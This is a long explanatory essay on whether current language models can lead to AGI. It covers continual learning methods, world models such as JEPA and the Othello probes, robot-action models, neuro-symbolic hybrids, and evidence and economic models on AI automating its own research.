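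An agent can keep what it has learned after a session ends by writing notes. Before the next job, the harness searches the notes and puts the relevant ones into the context window. This works well for facts, such as where the company keeps its logo, but Patel doubts that it works for skills. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then sending that student away and giving written advice to the next. He argues that no set of instructions would enable a beginner to play well.

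The analogy is persuasive about beginners, but a large model is often more like an experienced player who has joined a new band and could benefit from a page of notes on how the band likes its songs played. Notes will therefore help most where the model already has the underlying skill, and least where good work depends on judgements that nobody can put into words.

### Titans: a memory that trains while the model reads

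In test-time training, part of the model keeps learning while in use. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe Google's design, which places a small memory network inside a larger model. The larger model turns each token into a key and a value, roughly a cue and the information that should go with it. The memory *M* should output the value *v* when given the key *k*, and its error is ℓ = ‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖². After each token, its weights change as follows:

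> *S*ₜ = η*S*ₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ
>
> *M*ₜ = (1 − α)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

The gradient ∇ℓ tends to be large when the memory's output was badly wrong, so surprising material changes the memory most. θ sets the size of that change. η sets how much of the previous change carries over, because what follows a surprise may matter too. α sets how much the memory forgets. During ordinary training, the larger model learns how to adjust all three for each token.

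In the smallest case, the memory is a single number that starts at 0, the key is 1 and the value is 10. With θ at 0.1, η at 0.5 and no forgetting (α = 0), the memory outputs 2.0 after one encounter with this pair, 4.6 after two and 7.0 after three. If α then rises to 0.1 and η falls to 0, ten tokens that cause no surprise shrink the memory to 2.4.

Google tested models with up to 760 million parameters. In one test, a model had to recover an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of other text. The best version of Titans succeeded 95.2% of the time, while three earlier designs that also compress what they read scored zero. Removing the forgetting term lowered the memory module's accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%. These are strong results for remembering within one long text, but they don't measure whether a model improves from one job to the next.

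For *Titans Revisited* (2025), Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri built their own small version of Titans because Google had not released its code and the original paper left important details unclear. In predicting which film a user would watch next, the model scored 0.44 with the memory and 0.34 without it, on a scale where 1 means it always ranks the right film first. An established system scored 0.45. The memory mostly made up for the damage done by cutting each user's history into short pieces.

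They also froze everything except the memory and kept training it on news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made it worse. They suggest that the frozen part of the model may not have been able to use what the memory learned. Their texts had at most 512 tokens, so this is weak evidence about a large version of Titans, but it shows that adding a trainable memory to a fixed model doesn't guarantee useful learning. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies test-time training to agents that learn from recordings of past behaviour and whose choice of action can depend on remembering much earlier events.

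### Nested Learning: weights that change at different speeds

Nested Learning, also from Google, goes further by updating weights that hold a model's general knowledge. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in training, never change during use. Behrouz and colleagues update these blocks at rates between these extremes, some often to adapt quickly and others rarely to preserve older knowledge. If a fast block loses knowledge, a slower one may still hold it and help restore it.

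This method can start from an existing model. The researchers took Llama 3 models with roughly 3 and 8 billion parameters, allowed their feed-forward blocks to update at different speeds, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The control models received the same extra training, but their blocks stayed fixed during use, so they could learn only from their context.

In the first experiment, the models had to sort texts into categories that arrived in stages, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. The modified models were the most accurate on all three datasets, ahead of the control and elastic weight consolidation. In another experiment, a model learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, into English. The control performed adequately when it learned each language separately, but far worse when it learned one after the other. A version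 with three extra levels of memory learned them one after the other and almost matched the control's results from learning them separately.

The translation result is the most encouraging of these, because it tests learning in sequence and the control had the same extra training. However, the sequence had only two languages, and the control still had its context, so the experiment doesn't compare the method with having no memory at all. The extra levels also helped little with some kinds of recall. When small models had to find one of several similar items in 16,000 tokens, an ordinary transformer scored 61.4% and one with the new blocks scored 60.8%. These results don't show whether the method would preserve a leading model's abilities through months of varied work.

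### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton propose a more radical change in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect learning from human data to reach its limits and want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. These agents would have one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations, and would act through software and machines as well as dialogue. Their rewards would come from measurable consequences, and they might develop ways of reasoning that people don't use. A health agent, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and learn from changes in heart rate.

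A model trained with RLVR also learns from its own attempts, but developers prepare the tasks and the checks, and training ends before release. The model can try the same maths problem eight times from the same starting point, whereas the health agent gets only one attempt at each month. The agent's advice changes what it observes next. If the person sleeps better, the cause may be the advice or cooler weather.

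It would also get far less feedback. The RLVR experiment by Cheng and colleagues used about 1.6 million attempts. An agent that finished one project a week would need about 30,000 years to get that many results, though 10,000 copies pooling their results would need only about three. Patel considers such pooling a huge advantage over people, since one AI could in effect learn every job at once. But knowing one company's preferences may not help at another, and many companies would refuse to share their data.

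Parts of this programme can extend existing models. One of the essay's examples, DeepMind's AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. A language model could similarly supply an agent's initial knowledge. Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, wants agents to learn from their own experience rather than from people. According to Sequoia Capital, he thinks that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and that any agent needs constant updating because the world is so complicated.

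Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the clearest attempt to replace language models. His best precedent for avoiding human data is AlphaZero, which beat the leading chess program Stockfish without studying any human games. Chess has exact rules, a clear winner and as many practice games as a computer can play, but running a clinic has none of these. Transformer reports that Ineffable has no product yet and probably won't for some time. Marblestone sees an advantage in keeping the language model because training on human writing gives it something close to ordinary human values.

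In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed another combination, in which one part of the system would learn by observing, another would learn by acting, and a controller would manage both (The Indian Express, *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, 2026). At present, human engineers collect new data and retrain the model when conditions change.

### Would long context and frequent retraining be enough?

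Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects a gradual transition. In his reply to Patel, he describes developers fine-tuning models every week and eventually every day, increasingly on data from real jobs, until automated research produces a more elegant method. He gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel's date was 2032.

Greenblatt thinks that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. He sees the difference between models and people as one of degree, since models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, according to the publication Transformer.

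*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* discusses companies that build practice environments to teach models skills such as web browsing or using Excel. Patel argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But the work can be worthwhile even if models will soon learn on the job, because a model that can use Excel today is worth selling, and people also go to school before they learn at work. Patel himself expects partial versions of continual learning first, with the human-level version perhaps taking another five to ten years.

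Frequent retraining seems well suited to knowledge that many users share, and notes seem well suited to local facts that someone can write down. The two sides disagree mainly about local know-how that is hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of what one audience will enjoy.

An experiment could test this by giving agents 100 jobs from one organisation in random order, with feedback after each. One version would have its memory wiped after every job, another would keep its notes and context, and a third would also update its weights. Newly hired people would do the same jobs. If the wiped version succeeded on 50% of the last 20 jobs, and both other versions matched the people at 80%, notes and long context would be enough for that work. If the version with notes reached only 65% while the one that updated its weights reached 80%, fixed weights would be the obstacle. If both reached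 only 65%, neither method would be enough. Repeating some early jobs at the end would show whether the agents had forgotten how to do them, and changing a company rule halfway through would show whether they could unlearn the old one.

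## Are world models, bodies or symbolic reasoning needed?

An agent that learned from every job might still lack something it needs for general intelligence. Yann LeCun argues that today's language models cannot predict the effects of their own actions, and that training them on more text won't change this. In May 2025, he said of reaching human-level AI by just scaling up LLMs, "This is just not going to happen" (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). According to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he accepts that the models are useful and have a market.

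His argument, as he gave it in an April lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), runs roughly like this:

1. To choose actions well, a system has to predict their consequences.
2. This requires a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action.
3. Systems trained to predict text don't acquire a world model, least of all one of the physical world.
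4. So developers need a different kind of system, which learns from video, sound and other sensory data.

Step 1 is too strong if taken literally, because a system can learn good habits by trial and error without predicting anything. But habits help little in situations the system has never met, so the step is reasonable for a system meant to be general. Step 3 matters most, and researchers can test it. LeCun is much less confident that his alternative will work than that language models will fail. He told the audience that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

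### How JEPA works

A model that predicts every pixel of a video of a tree has to guess where each leaf will be. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) avoids this by predicting a summary instead. In the video version, training goes as follows:

1. The training program hides parts of a video clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into a list of numbers, known as a representation.
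3. Another network, the predictor, estimates the representation of the hidden parts.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the representation that the predictor should have produced.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The encoder could make prediction perfect by producing the same numbers for every video, but those numbers would be useless. Developers discourage this by setting the copy's weights to a running average of the encoder's past weights instead of training the copy directly.

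To plan, the system needs a picture of the desired result. It encodes this picture and the current camera image, then looks for the action *a* that minimises

> distance(*a*) = ‖*P*(*z*, *a*) − *g*‖

Here *z* is the representation of the current image, *g* is that of the goal, and *P* is the predictor. Suppose the representation were just a gripper's position along a line, with the gripper now at 0 cm and the goal at 10 cm. If the predictor estimates that three possible actions would move the gripper to 4, 9 and −3 cm, the distances to the goal are 6, 1 and 13 cm, so the planner chooses the second action. The robot carries out one action, then takes a new picture and plans again, which limits the effect of a wrong prediction.

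Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested this method at Meta, where LeCun then worked. They trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video and froze it. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of how the arm had moved. Nobody labelled which attempts had succeeded. Finally, they installed the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and gave it ten attempts at each task in each laboratory:

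| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Octo is an open robot model that learned to imitate recorded demonstrations. It maps images directly to actions, without predicting the results of those actions.

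The results are good evidence that a system can learn most of what it needs for simple movements by watching, but with only 20 attempts per task, a result of 80% is compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to 94%. V-JEPA 2 also placed the box more often than it grasped it, although placing a box requires grasping it, so chance or differences in set-up probably mattered. For the placing tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages and switched between them on a fixed schedule. People therefore did the higher-level planning, which LeCun thinks language models cannot do. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, and they report that predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

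Predicting summaries did have a clear practical advantage over predicting pixels. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action. Cosmos, a video generator that the researchers adapted for planning, took four minutes while considering a tenth as many options, and never placed an object successfully.

V-JEPA 2 doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about scaling. A larger encoder, more videos, longer training and sharper images together raised its average accuracy at recognising objects and actions by four percentage points. When Assran and colleagues attached the encoder to a language model, the combination did very well at answering questions about videos. LeCun's method could therefore turn out to be a way to extend language models as well as replace them.

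### Do language models have world models?

The best-known evidence against step 3 comes from the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT model trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the model had to predict legal moves, not good ones. Researchers then trained a probe, a simple program, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, and it largely succeeded. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match, so the model was using this information.

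*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. So Step 3 is false if it means that predicting a sequence can never produce an internal model of what generated it. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and a model can represent a position well enough to continue a familiar game without being able to handle an unfamiliar one.

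*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that legal moves can be misleading evidence of a world model. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 spaces, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random and remembers nothing will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

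For a more realistic test, the researchers used the street map of Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections. They generated millions of routes between the starting points and destinations of real taxi rides, turned them into directions such as "east, north", and trained transformers to predict the next turn. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips. A probe could read the model's current location over 90% of the time, so by the standards of the Othello experiments, the model had learned the map.

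Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours by occasionally replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. The model had learned to produce good routes but not how to recover from detours. Its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%.

The training data greatly affected how well the models coped with forced changes. A model trained on random wanderings still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. But it often failed to recognise that two routes to the same intersection allow the same next turns, and the map researchers reconstructed from its routes included streets running in impossible directions. Likewise, among the Othello models, one trained on randomly generated games coped with forced changes to its moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Published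 writing probably resembles the championship games, since people mostly record sensible choices. Reinforcement learning might help by exposing a model to the results of its own mistakes, but the study did not test this.

### Kepler or Newton?

A model that can handle a detour may still not understand its world well enough to answer a different kind of question. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where Mars will be. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains why they move that way, and also applies to falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to test whether it would learn Newton's law.

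The transformer predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on planets and trained it to predict the rest. If it had learned Newton's law, this should have been easy, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance between them. Its predictions were poor, and they implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. A simple statistical method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

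Three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did badly on a smaller version of the test. Each received a planet's path with ten force values and had to fill in the other 440. This is weaker evidence, since the models were not told that the numbers were forces. They had surely learned Newton's law from their training text, so the test mainly shows that they did not recognise when to apply it.

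The paper also contains evidence that models can reuse what they learn from predicting sequences. A transformer first trained on Othello moves learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same network without that training.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits to how the transformer received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two distant ones. The new study used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 past positions, a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly. With two, it recovered the force almost perfectly, because Newton's law requires only a planet's position and velocity,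 and two positions are enough to estimate the velocity.

The version with 100 positions predicted orbits better, but its solution was less general and less like Newton's law. This is a problem for the claim that lower prediction error brings deeper understanding. The comparison is also a problem for the claim that transformers can't learn physical laws. The results don't transfer easily to large models, because the networks were small and Liu and colleagues had to know what to look for. A probe shows only that information is present, and they did not check whether the model would use it for a new task.

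Evidence on current language models is more mixed. *World Agent* (2026) tested eight of them on predicting how a simulated world would develop. The best scored between 0.56 and 0.72 out of 1 when they had the world's rules in machine-readable form. Without those rules, no model scored above 0.15. The models could often still identify which rules would apply, but not the exact values that would result. A person could hardly calculate exact values without the rules either, so the drop reflects the models' reliance on written rules more than a lack of understanding. GPT-6 Astra had no written rules on ARC-AGI-3, and its results there are strong evidence that a language model can build a usable model of a small, unfamiliar world while it acts. They are much weaker evidence that it can do the same for the physical world.

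Asking what would have happened otherwise is harder still, and JEPA does not escape the difficulty. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers a boat pushed by a hidden current. The paper proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot, on its own, work out what a different action would have led to under the same current, however much data it has. The proposed remedy is

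> other outcome ≈ actual outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action

Suppose the model predicted that steering north would take the boat 10 metres north, but the boat also drifted 2 metres east. If the model predicts that steering west would have taken it 10 metres west, the formula adds the 2-metre eastward drift and gives 8 metres west, which correctly includes the current. On four simulators, the formula raised the share of variation that JEPA models explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The limit applies to any world model trained in this way, so it doesn't favour either JEPA or language models.

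### Bodies and robot-action models

Some definitions of AGI include physical work and others don't. Whether a system must learn through a body to become intelligent is a separate question. V-JEPA 2 gives little support to the idea that it must, because over 99.9% of its training video came from the internet rather than a robot.

Developers can also extend an existing large model to control a robot. They start with a model trained on text and images, divide the range of each movement into numbered intervals, and treat those numbers as tokens. They can then train the model on a demonstration as they would on any other sequence, with a camera image and the instruction "put the apple in the bowl" followed by numbers for moving and closing the gripper. They hope that a model that can already recognize an apple will need demonstrations only to learn how to move.

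Google DeepMind's RT-2 gave early support for this in 2023. It succeeded about 62% of the time with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for a predecessor without its broad training on web data. In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes outside its training data. The robot could do chores such as putting dishes in a sink, though not reliably. It did better in new homes when developers had trained it in a wider variety of homes. As with the taxi routes, variety in the training data seems to matter a lot.

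These results support extending language models to physical work, but household chores are still far short of the range of work a human tradesperson can do. V-JEPA 2's large lead over Octo is only weak evidence against this approach, because Octo is a small model trained mainly on robot data, not one built from a large language model.

Robot training data is much scarcer than text. The publication Transformer reports that companies pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. Video generators such as Google's Genie 3 can create worlds in which agents practise, but only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. World Labs, which makes a similar system, says such generators capture "what a viewer would see, not what is". Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a language model from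 2019.

### Joining a language model to a program

In a hybrid system, a neural network proposes ideas and a symbolic program checks them or searches through their consequences. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, is a clear example. Suppose it has to prove that a triangle *ABC* with sides *AB* and *AC* of equal length also has equal angles at *B* and *C*:

1. The symbolic program applies rules of geometry to derive everything it can from the given facts. It doesn't reach the conclusion.
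2. A language model suggests adding a point *D* halfway between *B* and *C*.
3. The program now finds that triangles *ABD* and *ACD* have the same three side lengths, so they are congruent and the angles at *B* and *C* are equal.
4. If it had failed again, the language model would have suggested another addition.

On 30 olympiad problems, AlphaGeometry's symbolic program solved 14 alone, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with a language model, so both components were necessary for the full result. But DeepMind trained the small language model from scratch on computer-generated geometry. AlphaGeometry is therefore evidence for combining a language model with a symbolic program, but not for extending an existing large model this way.

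AlphaProof comes closer to that. It started from a pretrained language model and learned to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program can check every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of six problems in ordinary language, without a proof checker. The hybrid design reached olympiad level sooner, but it wasn't necessary for reaching that level.

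Mathematical work in 2026 has further increased the value of formal proof checking. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra helped to formalise its proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which means rewriting it so that a program can verify each step. New results, unlike olympiad problems, have no known solution to compare against, and few people are qualified to read them. A proof checker can therefore extend both verification and reinforcement learning to unsolved problems. But mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

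How much the checker contributes depends on when developers use it. If a model writes a proof alone and Lean only confirms it, the ability is in the model, but if the model finds the proof by using Lean's error messages from a thousand failed attempts, the ability belongs to the model and Lean together. Checking can also improve a model during training, after which the model may no longer need it.

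Outside mathematics, a language model can write its own world model as a program. *Code over Words* (2026) addresses language models' tendency to keep assuming that familiar objects behave as usual when a game's rules have changed. In its system, a language model turns the current rules into Python code, an ordinary planning program uses the code to search for good actions, and the language model rewrites the code whenever the rules change. The language model therefore doesn't need an internal world model that fits every situation if it can write a correct one when needed.

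Writing a correct symbolic program is still difficult. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 game programs that ran and passed basic validity checks, and found that only 28 exactly matched the reference version. The main error was adding things that did not belong, such as bids the instructions explicitly ruled out. Some mismatches may be harmless, because a situation can have several reasonable descriptions. But a symbolic program applies whatever rules it contains, including wrong ones, so the language model that writes it still needs good judgement.

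### Marcus's case for hybrids

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need symbolic components. In his view, networks learn well from examples but apply rules unreliably to cases unlike those examples, whereas a symbolic rule such as *x* + *y* works for any two numbers. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) adds that reasoning models have improved mostly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, and that this progress is unlikely to extend as well to the open-ended world. He sees support for his position in systems like AlphaGeometry and in language models that write and run code.

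Critics often cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods using a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human ways of thinking. Olympiad mathematics supports their case, since models working in ordinary language overtook the specialised hybrids within a year. Claims for newer hybrids can also be hard to verify. Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs says its system invented a strong, light and flexible material with a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. When two Transformer journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers. Scientists had published papers on such structures for decades, so neither design was necessarily a new idea.

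Marcus is right that many of the most capable systems combine networks with symbolic tools. This counts against the claim that a larger network alone is enough, but not against building AGI from existing language models, because a model that writes a program, runs it and interprets the results is an extended language model. If every use of a calculator or proof checker makes a system a hybrid, almost any successful agent will confirm Marcus's view, and no result could refute it. His view would be much more informative if he named a symbolic component that developers must build in because a language model needs it but could not write it for itself.

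## Can present models build their successors?

Today's large models may lack something essential, such as continual learning or a reliable world model, and still lead to AGI if they can help researchers develop what is missing. An AI that did AI research would mainly need to be good at experiments, mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning has already brought large gains in the last two. It wouldn't need to know how to run a clinic or clear a kitchen. A developer could run thousands of copies at once, and each improvement the copies found could make the next generation better at AI research.

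The process of models building their successors is usually called recursive self-improvement, but two METR researchers note that people use the term very differently. Some apply it to any feedback from AI systems to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that no longer involves people. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires the gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next, so a single model that improved its successor would not be enough. Agents could write code much faster than people without speeding up research by the same amount, and they could speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

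### Which parts of research can agents do?

Suppose a team wants a model to retain what it learns after release. Its project might have five parts:

1. The team chooses a question, such as whether updating only a small share of the weights would prevent forgetting.
2. It designs an experiment, with a suitable control and tests of both old and new skills.
3. It writes the code.
4. It runs the training and fixes whatever breaks.
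5. It judges whether the result is real and what to try next.

The evidence is strongest for coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to the blog Gaugr, the report also says that the speedup Claude achieved on a code optimisation test rose from 3 times to 52 times in under a year.

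The more inefficient a program is to begin with, the more it can be sped up. METR tried a harder case, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants have cut the training time 33-fold in 82 steps. METR had six models start from the 78th record, with budgets of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that agents have made only small contributions so far. METR roughly estimated that people needed 16 hours, or about $2,500, to gain each further 1% in speed. An agent that spent $10,000 would therefore have to gain more than 4% to be better value than a person.

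Agents are also useful for running experiments, and OpenAI's agents succeed at most tasks that involve monitoring training runs. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped offering them.

There is less evidence that agents can design experiments and judge the results. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step in research sessions with the choice a person had made. According to gentic.news, the best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that models are acquiring some research judgement, but choosing the next step in somebody else's project is a much smaller decision than choosing which project to start. Models failed to design useful evaluations for METR.

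Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more of the research process at once. They took two research questions from unpublished work for the NeurIPS conference and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are a reason for caution about the coding figures, because the agents failed for reasons other than their engineering.

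There is hardly any evidence about how well models choose research questions. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, even in August 2026, and says that people still set its research priorities. This could mean that agents are bad at planning, or only that researchers prefer to do it themselves.

### What the developers' figures measure

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. Over the previous six months, OpenAI's agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Ramez Naam estimated from the company's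 data that its agents had an 80% time horizon of only about 16 minutes. OpenAI's claim can still be true, because a system can complete some tasks that take days while often failing at short ones.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure counts the time agents spend running, whether or not they produce anything useful. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

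By Anthropic's measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (AI has no part in the work) to AL5 (AI does everything without a person involved). Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 (close collaboration) or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured has reached AL5.

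The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work gets done. If the 26% took no human time and the rest took as long as before, a project would need 74% of the original time, so research would be about 1.35 times faster. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

Newer statements add little evidence. At an Amazon conference in December 2026, Sam Altman said that AI progress had accelerated sharply that year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, but Business Standard (2026) reports no measurements to support this. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

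### From faster code to faster research

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were each merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates what this implies for research. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI has not helped with the other half, and that extra code is worth less and less. A standard economic formula then gives

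> research output per person = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the old level

The estimate changes little if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. It changes more if the new code is worse, which is possible because AI may use more lines to do the same thing and researchers may now build conveniences they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa therefore settles on about 2.5 times, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

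Research also needs chips to run experiments on, and faster researchers do not create more chips. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make research only about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to be 3.5 times as productive.

This fits Anthropic's own assessment. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company said it was "well short of" a sustained doubling in its pace of progress due to AI, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. In a poll of 130 research staff the month before, the median estimate was that the model had multiplied their output by about four. METR had found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the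 framing of its questions. But even if the figure of four were accurate, it would not contradict the company's assessment by much, since it gives an overall gain of about 2.1 under Greenblatt's formula.

Like chips, human code review is a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it, which now limits how much of it the company can use.

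### When progress feeds on itself

Research that runs twice as fast brings progress forward, but it would not keep accelerating unless each improvement in AI sped up the research that followed. Economists have a standard model of how ideas build on earlier ideas, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. In a slightly adapted form, it is

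> d*A*/d*t* = θ*E*^λ *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency. If *A* doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute. d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* is rising.
- *E* is research effort, from people and AI systems together.
- λ is how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another.
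- β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find as *A* rises.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that doubling *A* also doubles *E*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as *A* rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger, even though no human work limits the pace. The table shows one case of each, and in both the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months.

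| Doubling of *A* | Months if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 | Months if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 9.7 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| 4th | 6.4 | 22.4 |
| 5th | 5.2 | 27.6 |
| 10th | 1.8 | 78.0 |

In the middle column, *A* would become infinite after 64 months. That can't happen, because algorithms have limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its use of that chip. The equation is useful only while such limits are far away. The right-hand column is a reason to doubt the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Even full automation would not cause an explosion if ideas became harder to find too quickly, and in many industries firms have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

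### Experiments take time and chips

The table assumes that all research effort grows along with *A*. If compute for experiments makes up 45% of effort, as in Greenblatt's formula, and the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling *A* multiplies effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Growth then accelerates only if 0.55λ exceeds β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, 0.55λ is 0.44, less than β, so growth in the table's accelerating case slows instead, with each doubling taking about 4% longer than the last.

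Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The supply of chips is also growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, roughly, which would multiply research effort by about 1.6 a year even if AI did none of the research. Progress could therefore be very fast without being self-sustaining. Better AI may also earn money to buy more chips, which could make progress accelerate even if better algorithms alone could not, though probably more slowly.

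More chips would not shorten every experiment. Suppose a project needs 30 days of thinking and coding, followed by a 30-day training run. If agents do the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 33 days instead of 60, and even infinitely fast agents could not finish it in under 30. A developer can run a hundred unrelated experiments at once, but experiments that each depend on the previous result must run one after another.

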